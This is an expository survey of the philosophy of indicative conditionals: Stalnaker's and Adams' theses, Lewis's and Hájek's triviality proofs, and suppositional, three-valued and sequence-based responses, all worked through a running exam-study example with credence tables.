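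3. By *Stalnaker's Thesis after learning*, that new credence equals his new credence in her passing given that she studied. He is certain that she passed, so it is 1.
4. If he learns instead that she failed, the same premises make his new credence in study → pass equal to 0. So P(study → pass | fail) = 0.
5. Putting both values into line 1 gives P(study → pass) = 1 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.40 = 0.60.
6. But Stalnaker's Thesis for his present credences gives P(study → pass) = P(pass|study) = 0.9.

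So 0.9 = 0.60, which is false, so at least one premise is false. The table shows the conflict. For the friend to have the right credence after hearing that she passed, study → pass must be true in all the worlds where she passes without studying (0.15). For him to have the right credence after hearing that she failed, it must be false in all the worlds where she fails without studying (0.35). It is then true in only 0.15 of the 0.50 where she doesn't study, but the thesis also requires it to be true in 0.45 of that 0.50.

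The premises can all hold only if P(pass|study) equals P(pass), so that studying is no evidence about passing. This is obviously wrong for most conditionals. Boylan and Mandelkern's example is "if the car crashes, the airbag will go off", which can be very probable even when the airbag is very unlikely to go off. People call this a triviality result because someone who satisfied the premises for every pair of propositions could not have positive credence in each of three mutually exclusive results, such as a distinction, an ordinary pass and a fail. His credence in a distinction given "a distinction or an ordinary pass" would have to be higher than his credence in a distinction, because the condition excludes a fail, but the proof makes them equal.

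### What learning does to the thesis

The result means that someone who satisfied Stalnaker's Thesis would stop satisfying it when he learned an ordinary fact. Suppose study → pass is true in nine-tenths of the worlds where the student passes without studying, and also in nine-tenths of those where she fails without studying. The friend begins with a credence of 0.9 in study → pass, as the Thesis requires. Then he hears that she failed. The worlds where she failed had a total credence of 0.40, and those among them where study → pass is true had 0.315, so his credence in study → pass is now about 0.79. But his credence that she passed given that she studied is now 0. A credence of 0.79 may be sensible for "if she had studied, she would have passed", but nobody who knows that she failed believes "if she studied, she passed".

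In a simplified version of the proof, Russell and Hawthorne use only the case where someone learns that the consequent is false (here, that the student fails). If study → pass must then have credence 0, it can't be true in any world where the student fails. So its probability can't be higher than the probability that she passes, and again 0.9 is too high.

The student learns what she has done before she learns the result, but this doesn't make her safe, because she can also learn things before she acts that are correlated with her choice. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that she is a diligent person. If she is diligent, she has a 0.8 chance of studying and would be certain to pass if she did. If she isn't, she has a 0.2 chance of studying and a 0.5 chance of passing if she does. Four-fifths of her credence in studying is in worlds where she is diligent, so her credence in passing given that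 she studies is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Suppose also that a candid friend could tell her on Friday which sort of person she is. Her credence in study → pass then has to be 1 if he says she is diligent and 0.5 if he says she isn't, by the same steps as in Lewis's proof. Before he speaks, it has to be the average of these, weighted by how likely each answer is. That average is 0.75, which is lower than her conditional credence of 0.9.

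Boylan and Mandelkern describe another kind of news that makes the thesis fail. Suppose the student learns only that either she will study or study → pass is true. This removes the 0.05 in the bottom right corner of the last table and nothing else. Her credence in study → pass rises to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, but her conditional credence stays at 0.9, because the news rules out no worlds where she studies. This argument depends on putting a conditional inside an "or" sentence and treating the whole as something she could learn, which a critic may refuse to do. The diligent student example uses only an ordinary fact about her.

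### Weaker assumptions about learning

Lewis's 1976 proof assumes that the friend could learn either a proposition or its negation, and nothing more. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) concedes that this assumes too much, because our total evidence on any occasion is very specific, and the more specific a proposition is, the less specific its negation is. He therefore assumes only that the propositions someone might learn form a finite partition. Suppose the friend will hear exactly one of "distinction", "ordinary pass" and "fail". His credence in a distinction is 0.35, and his credence in a distinction given that she studies is 0.6. If he hears "distinction", he should give "if she studies, she gets a distinction" credence 1, and if he hears either of the other results, he should give it 0. So his credence in the conditional now has to be 0.35,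 but the thesis requires 0.6.

One might still object that nobody should conditionalize, because it means giving credence zero to whatever the evidence seems to rule out. That is to be ready to bet against those possibilities at any odds, and we sometimes mistake our evidence. Lewis thinks that an ideally rational agent never mistakes its evidence, and should therefore conditionalize. But he accepts the objection for ordinary people, at least for the sake of argument, and turns to Jeffrey conditioning. Suppose one rumour raises the friend's credence in a pass from 0.6 to 0.7, and another raises it to 0.8. Under Jeffrey conditioning, his credences conditional on a pass and on a fail stay the same.

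| Passed | Studied and passed | Studied | Passed, given studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.5000 | 0.900 |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.933 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.6250 | 0.960 |

Under Jeffrey's formula, equal steps in the first column produce equal steps in his credence in any proposition. The second column goes up by 0.075 each time and the third by 0.0625. But the conditional credence in the last column is a ratio of those two, and it goes up by 0.033 and then by 0.027. So it can't be his credence in any one proposition throughout. This was the essential step in Lewis's proof, and it doesn't require anyone to become certain of anything.

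Some people find Adams' Thesis so compelling that they would rather conclude that learning doesn't work in any of these ways. Lewis replies that the proofs undermine only one explanation of Adams' Thesis, and others remain. In *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, Fitelson (2019) objects that the proofs rely on an implausibly strong idea of what it takes for a constraint on credences to be a rational requirement, an idea that Lewis himself later gave up in other contexts. A constraint could indeed apply to an agent at one time without applying at every later time. If Stalnaker's Thesis applied only to someone who had no evidence yet, for example, learning could not refute it. But the student already has a good deal of evidence, and a thesis restricted in that way would not explain what her 0.9 is a credence in.

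### Too few propositions

In 1989 Hájek published a proof that compares how many values credences and conditional credences can take when there are finitely many worlds. The proof doesn't involve learning.

Suppose there are only twenty worlds, all equally likely. To match the exam table, the student studies and passes in nine, studies and fails in one, passes without studying in three, and fails without studying in seven. Every proposition is a set of these worlds, so its probability is a multiple of 0.05. The conditional credence that she passes if she studies is 0.9, which is also the probability of any set of eighteen worlds. But she fails in eight worlds and studied in one of them, so the conditional credence that she studied if she failed is 1/8, or 0.125. No proposition has that probability, because a set of two worlds has probability 0.10 and a set of three has 0.15.

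Splitting each world into two would make 0.125 available but create other gaps. With N equally likely worlds (N at least 3), take a condition that is true in all but one of them and a consequent that is true in just one of those. The conditional credence is 1/(N − 1), which is more than one world's share and less than two worlds'. Hájek's result also covers finite cases where the worlds are not equally likely.

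His proof assumes nothing about how credences change, and it works even if the conditional expresses a different proposition for each agent. But whereas Lewis's proof raises a problem for a single conditional such as "if I study, I'll pass", this one applies only to the claim that every conditional credence has a matching proposition. It also assumes that there are finitely many worlds and that the conditional is a set of them. Some defenders of Stalnaker's Thesis avoid it by constructing a much richer space from sequences of worlds.

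### "She might pass"

Russell and Hawthorne do not use numerical credences in their proofs. They start from states of mind that change when someone supposes something, and consider only what each state rules out. They make two main assumptions. The first is that after supposing that the student fails, one rules out that she passes. The second, which they call Symmetry, is that if supposing X and then Y leads to absurdity, so does supposing Y and then X. Their version of Stalnaker's Thesis is that one rules out "if she studies, she passes" exactly when one would rule out "she passes" after supposing that she studies.

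Now we suppose that she fails and leave open whether she studied. Even if we add that she studied, we must still rule out that she passed, so by the thesis we must rule out "if she studies, she passes". By Symmetry, if we instead start by supposing "if she studies, she passes", we must rule out that she fails. But this is wrong, because she might fail by not studying.

The method works for other words too. It seems that if all you learn is that the student might pass, your credence that she passes should be above zero. Suppose "she might pass" expresses a proposition M that one can learn by conditionalizing. The proof then takes two lines, here roughly in the form given by Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*:

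1. Take someone who is certain that she fails but gives M some credence. If he learns M, his credence that she passes should rise above zero.
2. But conditionalizing can't raise a credence from zero, so it stays at zero.

So nobody who is certain that she fails can reasonably give M any credence. It follows that "she might pass" implies that she passes, which it plainly doesn't. Goldstein (2017) proves similar results for "probably" in *Triviality Results for Probabilistic Modals*. It would be surprising if the problems with these words were unrelated. The words all seem to describe a state of information, and conditionalizing treats them as if they described the world.

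### What to give up

One way to keep Adams' Thesis and avoid the contradiction is to deny that conditionals express propositions. The student's 0.9 is then a relation between two propositions, as Jeffrey thought, and "if I study, I'll pass" expresses that relation. Denying only that conditionals have truth values isn't enough, because the proofs don't use the notion of truth. Lewis suggested also forbidding sentences that join a conditional to something else with "and", or restricting the rule for adding probabilities. Russell and Hawthorne show that neither change blocks their proof, which doesn't use such sentences or that rule. The view must also deny that one can have a credence in a conditional, learn it or suppose it in the ordinary way. Some versions give conditionals a third value when the antecedent is false.

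Another option is to let "if she studies, she passes" express different propositions relative to different credences. Lewis says that his proofs don't touch this view. The proof then fails at line 4, because the sentence expresses a new proposition after the friend learns that the student failed. The new proposition has credence 0, but the old one may still have a credence of 0.79. Boylan and Mandelkern find it natural to let the proposition depend on the speaker's evidence, since there is no obvious reason why Alice's credences should fit a conditional that depends on Billy's. But then we have to explain what the student and her friend disagree about when they argue over whether she'll pass if she studies.

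We could also change the rule of learning. In dynamic semantics, the meaning of a sentence is a rule for changing a state of information, and the order of the changes can matter. Someone who accepts "if she studies, she passes" and then hears that she failed concludes that she didn't study. But someone who first hears that she failed, and doesn't know whether she studied, rejects the conditional. People seem to reason this way, and doing so violates Symmetry. Russell and Hawthorne think this approach is the most promising way to keep the thesis. But their simple model covers only conditionals that someone accepts or rules out completely, so it doesn't yet allow a credence of 0.9, and they don't claim that it is realistic.

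## Conditional credences without conditional propositions

Lewis's proof is about the proposition that "if I study, I'll pass" supposedly expresses, but on the suppositional view the sentence doesn't express one. Believing it means being confident of passing on the supposition of studying, so a student who believes it to degree 0.9 just has a conditional credence of 0.9 in passing given studying. The best-known defenders of this view are Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, Edgington calls the parties to the debate Hook, who thinks "if" is the material conditional; Arrow, who thinks conditionals have truth conditions of some other kind; and Supp, who holds the suppositional view.

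For Supp, Adams' Thesis needs no separate explanation. The thesis also fits much of what psychologists find when they ask people how probable a conditional is. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's answers match the conditional probability for many kinds of conditional. Some researchers think there are exceptions when the antecedent doesn't make the consequent more likely.

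Adams thought that "true" has no clear ordinary sense for conditionals, especially those with false antecedents. But he admitted that if the student studies and passes, we feel compelled to say that events have verified "if I study, I'll pass", and that if she studies and fails, they have falsified it. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, think that anyone who accepts Supp should explain this. They can do so by comparing the conditional to a bet on her passing that is called off if she doesn't study. The bettor wins in the first case and loses in the second, yet nobody thinks that a bet is a proposition.

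### Inferences from uncertain premises

If conditionals are neither true nor false, we can't define a good inference as one that preserves truth. Adams proposed a test that uses probabilities instead. The uncertainty of a sentence is one minus its probability, and an inference passes if the uncertainty of its conclusion can never exceed the total uncertainty of its premises.

For example, the student can infer "I'll pass" from "if I study, I'll pass" and "I'll study". The premises have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5, and the conclusion has an uncertainty of 0.4. The inference passes the test whatever the numbers are, because she can fail in only two ways. She may not study, which has a probability equal to the second premise's uncertainty, or she may study and fail, which has a probability of at most the first premise's uncertainty.

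Transitivity, the inference from "if A, B" and "if B, C" to "if A, C", doesn't always preserve high probability. In an example from Égré and colleagues, you live in a dry, sunny place. It is very probable that if it rains tomorrow you will work from home, and very probable that if you work from home you will work on the balcony. But it is not at all probable that if it rains you will work on the balcony.

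The inference from "either not A or B" to "if A, B", which logicians call Or-to-If, fails too. The student has credence 0.95 that either she won't study or she'll pass, but only 0.9 that she'll pass if she studies, so her uncertainty doubles. It can grow much more. In an example of Edgington's, someone is 90 per cent confident that it is eight o'clock, and so at least as confident that it is eight or eleven, but he isn't 90 per cent confident that if it isn't eight, it's eleven. Or-to-If probably looks valid because if we are certain of the premise and still think the antecedent possible, we can be certain of the conclusion. For this reason Égré and colleagues have one logic for certain premises and another for uncertain ones.

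Adams's theory assigns probabilities to simple conditionals but not to more complicated ones. The student can say "if I study I'll pass, and if I don't I'll fail", and her friend may find this more or less likely. Several theories try to assign probabilities to such sentences without treating conditionals as ordinary propositions.

### A value for "void"

In the 1930s de Finetti gave conditionals three values, by analogy with a bet that is called off if its condition isn't met. "If I study, I'll pass" is true if the student studies and passes, false if she studies and fails, and void if she doesn't study. Égré and colleagues calculate the probability of a sentence by leaving out the worlds where it is void and dividing the credence in worlds where it is true by the total credence that remains. Here that is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. They can therefore derive Adams' Thesis from a theory of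 when conditionals are true, whereas Adams had to assume it.

Gilio, Over and colleagues (2023), in *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems*, follow de Finetti's later work and replace "void" with a number. They treat the conditional as a random quantity, a number that depends on how things turn out. It is 1 if A and B are both true, 0 if A is true and B is false, and P(B|A) if A is false.

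| | Credence | Three values | Random quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | true | 1 |
| Study and fail | 0.05 | false | 0 |
| Not study | 0.50 | void | 0.9 |

The expectation of this random quantity, the average of its values weighted by her credences, is 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.90. In betting terms, the quantity is what the called-off bet pays, including the refund, and its expectation is the fair price. An advantage over de Finetti's original three values is that "if I study, I study" has the value 1 even when she doesn't study.

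This can look circular, because the definition uses the student's conditional credence to fix a value and then recovers the same credence as an average. Sanfilippo and colleagues reply that she first decides what price to pay for the called-off bet, and the quantity has a third value only after that. Égré and colleagues object that this order is wrong, since the probability of a sentence should depend on when it is true. Their objection is a good one against anyone who hopes to explain the 0.9 as an expectation, but it matters less to Supp, who thinks the conditional credence comes first and needs the random quantity only to calculate with compounds.

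### Where Lewis's proof stops

Suppose that the friend in Lewis's proof paid $0.90 for a bet that the student passed, to be called off if she didn't study. He then hears that she passed, but not whether she studied. His credence that she studied is now 0.75, so his ticket is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.975 dollars. If he hears instead that she failed, his credence that she studied is 0.125, and the ticket is worth 0.125 × 0 + 0.875 × 0.9 = 0.7875 dollars.

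Lewis's proof needs the values 1 and 0 here. They are the fair prices of a new ticket, which is a called-off bet the friend makes after he hears whether she passed. If she passed, he will get either a dollar or his money back, so he has reason to buy at any price below a dollar. If she failed, he will get either nothing or his money back, so he shouldn't pay anything.

| What the friend hears | Old ticket (refunds $0.90) | New ticket (refunds its own price) |
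|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| She passed | 0.975 | 1 |
| She failed | 0.7875 | 0 |
| Average of the last two, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The old ticket's value has to average out because it is the same ticket throughout. The new tickets differ because each refunds a different amount. Lewis's proof uses the new tickets' values and requires them to average to 0.90. He could require this because he was discussing a proposition, and learning the result doesn't change which worlds a proposition is true in. But it does change the random quantity's third value, from 0.9 to 1 or 0. Gilio and Sanfilippo and their colleagues therefore avoid the contradiction by rejecting the premise called *Fixed proposition*. Their friend does end up with a credence of 1 or 0 in the conditional, as he should, but his earlier credence of 0.9 was in something different.

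Égré and colleagues reject a different step of the proof. On their theory, "if she passed, then if she studied, she passed" does have probability 1, and "if she failed, then if she studied, she passed" has probability 0. They deny that we can average these with the weights 0.6 and 0.4, because the law of total probability doesn't hold for sentences that can be void. In the exam table, those weights include worlds where she didn't study, which don't count towards the probability of the conditional. She passes in 0.9 of the worlds where she studies and fails in 0.1 of them, and averaging with those weights gives the correct value, 0.9.

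### "If I study I'll pass, and if I don't I'll fail"

The student's credence is 0.9 in the first half of this sentence and 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 in the second half. The three theories give very different numbers for the whole sentence.

De Finetti counts an "and" sentence as true only if both halves are true. Here one half is always void, so the whole sentence is never true and its probability is 0. Gilio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a double-headed coin that someone will either toss or spin. "If he tosses it, it will land heads" and "if he spins it, it will land heads" are each certain, yet joining them with "and" gives a sentence with probability 0.

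Égré and colleagues use the logician William Cooper's rule for "and", which ignores a void half, so the sentence is true if she studies and passes, or doesn't study and fails. On the third approach, when one half is true and the other is void, the whole sentence has the probability of the void half. If both halves are void, the bettor gets back what he paid.

| | Credence | De Finetti | Cooper | Gilio and colleagues |
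|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | void | true | 0.7 |
| Study and fail | 0.05 | false | false | 0 |
| Not study and pass | 0.15 | false | false | 0 |
| Not study and fail | 0.35 | void | true | 0.9 |
| Probability or expectation | | 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Cooper's 0.80 is higher than her credence of 0.7 in the second half alone. This is impossible for ordinary propositions, because "A and B" can't be more probable than B. Égré and colleagues defend the result with an argument about bets. If the student studies and passes, a bet on the whole sentence wins, but a bet on the second half is called off. They also cite recent experiments by Santorio and Wellwood, in which people's reasoning with conditionals showed the same pattern.

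The 0.63 respects the ordinary limits. It equals 0.9 × 0.7 because the formula always multiplies the two credences when the antecedents exclude each other. That seems wrong in some cases. Suppose the student is certain that the examiner has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to mark honestly or to swap the results. If he marks honestly, she passes if and only if she studies. If he swaps them, she passes if and only if she doesn't. Her credence in each half of the sentence is 0.5. Her credence in the whole should, it seems, also be 0.5, because the sentence fits what will happen if the examiner is honest. Cooper's rule gives 0.5, but the product is 0.25. Gilio and colleagues acknowledge that critics have proposed counterexamples to their formula, and cite a separate paper that examines those counterexamples critically.

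A defender of Supp can also decline to assign the whole sentence a single credence. On this reply, the student asserts two conditionals and has one credence in each. Those two credences are enough for her to compare her prospects if she studies with her prospects if she doesn't. But in the examiner case she seems to have an opinion about the whole sentence, that is, about how her result depends on what she does. Her two credences of 0.5 don't capture that opinion.

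### Conditional event algebras

Rules like these belong to a conditional event algebra. Dambreville's *Deterministic Bayesian Logic* explains the idea as a response to Lewis. We keep the ordinary propositions as they are and put conditionals in a separate space, with their own rules for "and", "or" and "not". In most of these algebras, the negation of "if A, B" is "if A, not B", and the conjunction of "if A, B" and "if A, C" is "if A, B and C". The algebras differ in how they combine conditionals with different antecedents.

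Three-valued algebras give up some laws of Boolean logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose it rains on Sunday, and the student neither studies nor falls ill. On Cooper's rules the following sentences have different values, although Boolean logic treats them as equivalent:

- "It will rain, and either I'll pass if I study or I'll fall ill" is false. The conditional is void, so the part after "and" is false if she doesn't fall ill.
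- "Either it will rain and I'll pass if I study, or it will rain and I'll fall ill" is true. The rain makes the first half true.

De Finetti's rules keep this law but break another: adding "or" and a contradiction to a sentence should not change its probability. The contradiction "I'll pass if I study, and it's not the case that I'll pass if I study" is false when she studies and void when she doesn't. If we add it to "I'll pass" with "or", the result is true in the 0.60 where she passes, false in the 0.05 where she studies and fails, and void otherwise. Its probability is therefore 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92, whereas the probability of "I'll pass" alone is 0.60.

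Other algebras replace each world with an infinite sequence of worlds, and count the conditional as true if the student passes in the first world of the sequence in which she studies. The conditional is then an ordinary set of sequences, with probability 0.9, and all the laws of Boolean logic hold. But if the friend conditionalizes on her passing in the first world of the sequence, his credence in the conditional becomes 0.975 while his conditional credence becomes 1, so the two no longer match.

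Dambreville also says that in practice most conditional event algebras allow only one level of "if". His own logic has no such limit, and he proves that any probability function on the ordinary propositions can be extended to it. However, conditioning the extended function on some news gives a different result from conditioning first and then extending. He finds this somewhat counterintuitive, but the old ticket and the new one differ in the same way.

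### Conditionals inside conditionals

We put conditionals inside other conditionals, and the material conditional handles this badly. The lecture notes *“If”s* give a joke proof by Edgington. The first premise is that if there is no God, it is false that my prayers will be answered if I pray. The second is that I don't pray, and the conclusion is that there is a God. The argument is valid if we use the material conditional, because "if I pray, my prayers will be answered" is then true whenever I don't pray. Supp gives the first premise a better reading, on which my prayers won't be answered if God doesn't exist and I pray. On this reading, nothing about God's existence follows from the two premises.

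This paraphrase uses import-export, the principle that "if A, then if B, C" is equivalent to "if A and B, C". Égré and colleagues accept it without restriction. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who thinks English speakers accept, deny and profess ignorance of the two forms in the same circumstances, and they cite an experiment that seems to support his claim.

Gilio, Sanfilippo and their colleagues have to reject the import-export principle, and we have already seen a case where it fails on their theory. "If I pass and I study, I pass" has the value 1, but "if I pass, then if I study, I pass" has an expectation of only 0.975, the value of the friend's old ticket. If both had the value 1, Lewis's proof would succeed.

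They also have an argument against import-export that doesn't depend on Lewis. Consider "if either I don't study or I pass, then if I study, I pass". By import-export, this is equivalent to "if I study, and either I don't study or I pass, then I pass", which is certain. In their theory, a conditional of this sort is certain only if its consequent follows from its antecedent. Import-export would therefore make Or-to-If a good inference even from an uncertain premise, and we know it isn't. Égré and colleagues can avoid this conclusion because they give up the link between certain conditionals and good inferences when the premises are uncertain.

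McGee's own best-known example shows what each side has to pay. Before the American presidential election of 1980, Ronald Reagan was ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind both. The example is this:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Suppose the probabilities were 0.60 for Reagan, 0.35 for Carter and 0.05 for Anderson. By import-export the first premise is certain. The second has probability 0.65, but the conclusion has probability only 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. So the inference fails Adams's test, although it has the form "if A, B; A; so B". Égré and colleagues conclude that when the premises are uncertain, this form is reliable only if B is not itself a conditional.

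On the random-quantity theory, the first premise has an expectation of about 0.19. If a Republican wins, it is almost certainly Reagan, and then the inner conditional is void and takes its usual value of 0.125. This saves the form of inference, but the premise sounds obviously true, and it is hard to believe that anyone who understood it in 1980 would have given it 0.19. In this example, restricting the inference seems better than accepting that value.

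A conditional can also be the antecedent of another conditional, as in "if I'll pass if I study, then I'll study". De Finetti's rules reduce this to "if I study and pass, I study", which has probability 1. That is absurd, because the student isn't certain that she will study if studying helps. Cooper's table, which treats a void antecedent like a true one, gives 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. Gilio and colleagues get 0.5, which is her credence that she will study. On their view, the conditional has no bearing on whether its antecedent is true, which seems wrong in some cases where we learn a conditional from someone else.

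### When the antecedent has credence zero

The theories differ again about the student who has lost her notes and is certain that she won't study, but has a conditional credence of 0.4 in passing if she studies. Adams stipulated that P(B|A) is 1 whenever A has probability zero. Égré and colleagues similarly give probability 1 to any sentence that is certain to be void. "If I study, I'll pass" and "if I study, I'll fail" then both have probability 1, as they do when read as material conditionals.

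*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Cooper's three-valued conditional to the beliefs of language models. It starts from a joint probability distribution over the antecedent and the consequent, each of which can be true, false or neither. The conditional takes the consequent's value when the antecedent is true or neither, and is neither when the antecedent is false. The conditional's probability is again the share of true cases among the true and false ones. If there are no true or false cases, the paper treats the probability as undefined and leaves the pair out. This is better for the student than a probability of 1, but she still has no number to check her decision against.

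Gilio and colleagues let her assess P(pass|study) directly. In their version of Ramsey's test, she supposes that she studies, changes her other beliefs as little as consistency requires, and judges how likely she is to pass. If her answer is 0.4, the random quantity has the value 0.4 in every world she still considers possible, so its expectation is 0.4. Coherence doesn't determine her answer, and neither did the axioms of Popper and Rényi. After the exam, she would naturally express her 0.4 as "if I had studied, I would probably have failed". In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington argues that the suppositional view extends to conditionals of this kind.

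## Conditional propositions that depend on what the agent believes

We could also escape Lewis's proof by keeping conditional propositions but letting "if I study, I'll pass" express a different proposition when the student's evidence changes. This requires many more propositions than the exam table contains.

### Worlds drawn from an urn

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published the best-known way of supplying them in 1976. It works like drawing tickets from an urn. Each ticket describes a world, and the proportions match the student's credences, so she studies and passes on 45 per cent of the tickets. Drawing forever, and replacing each ticket before the next draw, produces an infinite sequence of worlds. The first is the actual world and settles all the ordinary facts, and the later ones matter only for conditionals. As in the conditional event algebras that use such sequences, "if she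 studies, she passes" is true when she passes in the first world of the sequence where she studies.

This can happen on the first draw, with probability 0.45. It can happen on the second, if she doesn't study in the first world and studies and passes in the next, which has probability 0.5 × 0.45. In total, the probability is

0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5² × 0.45 + ... = 0.45/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

The same sum works for any A and B. Each term is P(not A) times the one before, so the total is P(A and B)/(1 − P(not A)), which is the ratio formula. The sequences where A is never true have total probability zero if P(A) is above zero.

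Hájek proved that a finite set of worlds has too few propositions to match every conditional credence. The sequences also avoid this problem. Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, argues that we should have expected to need more possibilities anyway. Suppose a die has landed on 1. Someone who doesn't know this may wonder whether it landed on 5 if it landed on 5 or 6. If that question has an answer, the world where the die lands on 1 has to be divided in two, one for each answer, and other conditionals divide it further.

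It is less clear what makes the answer true. Two sequences can begin with the same world and differ over whether the student passes if she studies. So if she doesn't study, even all the ordinary facts don't determine the answer, and no evidence could settle it. Bacon accepts this for a coin that nobody flips. He compares our ignorance of how it lands if flipped with our uncertainty about whether a man with a borderline number of hairs is bald.

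The construction also doesn't explain where the 0.9 comes from, because we filled the urn using the student's credences. If her act credence is 0.8, the first term is 0.72, each later term is a fifth of the one before, and the sum is again 0.9. Any positive act credence gives the same answer, so someone who thinks she has no act credence could still accept that answer. But if the student is certain that she won't study, the urn contains no tickets where she does. Van Fraassen counts a conditional as true when its antecedent is true nowhere in the sequence, so "if I study, I'll pass" and "if I study, I'll fail" would both have probability 1.

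### Learning whether she is diligent

The student in the earlier example has credence 0.5 that she is diligent. If she isn't, she has a 0.2 chance of studying and a 0.5 chance of passing if she studies. Her candid friend now tells her that she isn't diligent.

This information is about the actual world, so she keeps only the sequences whose first world is one where she isn't diligent. In a fifth of these, she studies in the first world, and the conditional has a 0.5 chance of being true. In the rest, its truth depends on later worlds, which are still drawn from the old urn, so the chance is 0.9. Her credence in the conditional is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, but her conditional credence is 0.5. The random quantity's value of 0.975 in the previous section failed to match for the same reason.

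One remedy is to empty the urn and refill it according to her new credences. She now has credence 0.1 that she studies and passes and 0.8 that she doesn't study, so the series sums to 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. This works for any change of credence, including one by Jeffrey conditioning. But refilling the urn is not conditionalizing. All her credence is now in sequences where she is never diligent, and with the old urn these had a total probability of zero, because the product 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × … tends to zero. She could not have reached her new credences by conditionalizing on anything to which she gave positive credence.

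The other remedy is to let her conditionalize and change what the sentence expresses, so that worlds her evidence rules out no longer count. Once she knows that she isn't diligent, "if I study, I'll pass" is true in a sequence when she passes in the first world where she studies *and isn't diligent*.

| What the friend tells her | Credence in the old proposition | Credence in the new proposition | Pass, given study |
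|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| She is diligent | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| She isn't diligent | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The old proposition's values, 0.98 and 0.82, average to 0.90, as the laws of probability require. The values 1 and 0.50 average to 0.75, but the laws don't require any particular average here because the values belong to two different propositions.

### Conditionals indexed to evidence

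Boylan and Mandelkern call this idea Locality. An agent's credence in a conditional must match her conditional credence only if the conditional is indexed to her own total evidence. This restriction blocks Lewis's proof.

Bacon has an argument for this that is independent of the need to escape the proof, using an example of Edgington's. A car drives along a straight road until it runs out of petrol, somewhere between 0 and 100 miles away. Alice and Bob think every distance equally likely. Alice then checks the last 30 miles and doesn't find the car. Each of them considers "if the car went at least 50 miles, it went exactly 60". Counting in whole miles, Bob's credence should be 1/50 and Alice's 1/20. Now suppose they are both assessing Bob's proposition. Before Alice looked, she and Bob had the same credences, including 0.7 that the car stopped within 70 miles. If Alice's credence in Bob's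 proposition is 1/20 after she learns that the car stopped within 70 miles, Bob's must be at least 0.7 × 1/20, or 0.035. But Bob's credence is 1/50, or 0.02, so Alice must be assessing a different proposition.

Bacon turns this into a general thesis and proves that it is consistent. On some sequences, the match holds for every conditional, however many conditionals it contains, and for every agent who conditionalizes and knows what her evidence is. In his first model, only propositions without conditionals can be someone's total evidence, which blocks the argument in which the student learns just that either she will study or "if I study, I'll pass" is true. In his second model, any proposition can be evidence, but whether a conditional is true no longer depends only on which antecedent worlds the evidence leaves open.

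Uncertain learning is harder for this approach. Suppose a rumour raises the friend's credence in a pass from 0.6 to 0.7 without ruling out any world. If only ruling out worlds counts as a change in evidence, his evidence has not changed, and neither has the conditional proposition. His credence in that proposition becomes 0.7 × 0.975 + 0.3 × 0.7875, or about 0.919, while his conditional credence rises to 0.933. Bacon can reply that the friend became certain that he heard the rumour, and that this belief belongs in the index. The reply works only if every change of credence comes from becoming certain of some proposition, and Jeffrey devised his rule because he doubted that this is always so.

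We could instead index the conditional to the speaker's whole credence function. Bacon objects that two people who leave open the same possibilities would then say different things with the same conditional if they assigned those possibilities slightly different probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weak version of Stalnaker's Thesis, on which every possible belief state has some conditional that fits it, and says this version might have some credibility.

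### How far the match extends

Van Fraassen proved that his sequences make the probability of a simple conditional equal to the conditional probability of its consequent given its antecedent. He proved the same for conditionals that have one simple conditional as their antecedent or consequent. In *Sequence and Consequence*, Dorr and Mandelkern (2024) extend this result to any consequent and to antecedents that join simple conditionals with "and". They also report that Stalnaker proved, in a 1974 letter to van Fraassen, that given Stalnaker's own logic of conditionals, the equality can't hold in general when the antecedent has the form "either A, or if B then C".

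Kaufmann (2022), in *Bernoulli Semantics and Ordinal Semantics for Conditionals*, explains the problem with very complicated antecedents. To assess a conditional with another conditional in its antecedent, we move along the sequence until we reach a place where the inner conditional is true. Whether it is true there depends on later worlds, and whether it is true at the next place depends on nearly the same worlds. The places are therefore not independent draws, and in some cases the sum no longer gives the conditional probability. Bacon uses far longer sequences and skips a whole infinite block at a time, so each new place has its own worlds.

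Bacon's first model does not always preserve Reciprocity, a rule of Stalnaker's logic. Suppose that the student opens her notes if she studies, and studies if she opens her notes. By Reciprocity, if it is true that she passes if she studies, it is also true that she passes if she opens her notes. The model keeps the rule for examples like this, but the rule can fail when one of the antecedents contains a conditional, because the two antecedents may then lead to different worlds. Van Fraassen's sequences always preserve Reciprocity, so his match cannot hold for every conditional. Losing Reciprocity only for complicated antecedents seems a small drawback, since few people have firm opinions about those cases.

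Conversely, Dorr and Mandelkern ask what logic the sequences validate. The sequences validate all of Stalnaker's logic and two further principles, Flattening and Sequentiality. Flattening, which Dorr and Mandelkern find plausible, makes "if I study, then if I study and sleep well, I'll pass" equivalent to "if I study and sleep well, I'll pass". Sequentiality is so complicated that they find it hard to assess, but they suspect that it is invalid. Longer sequences do not validate it.

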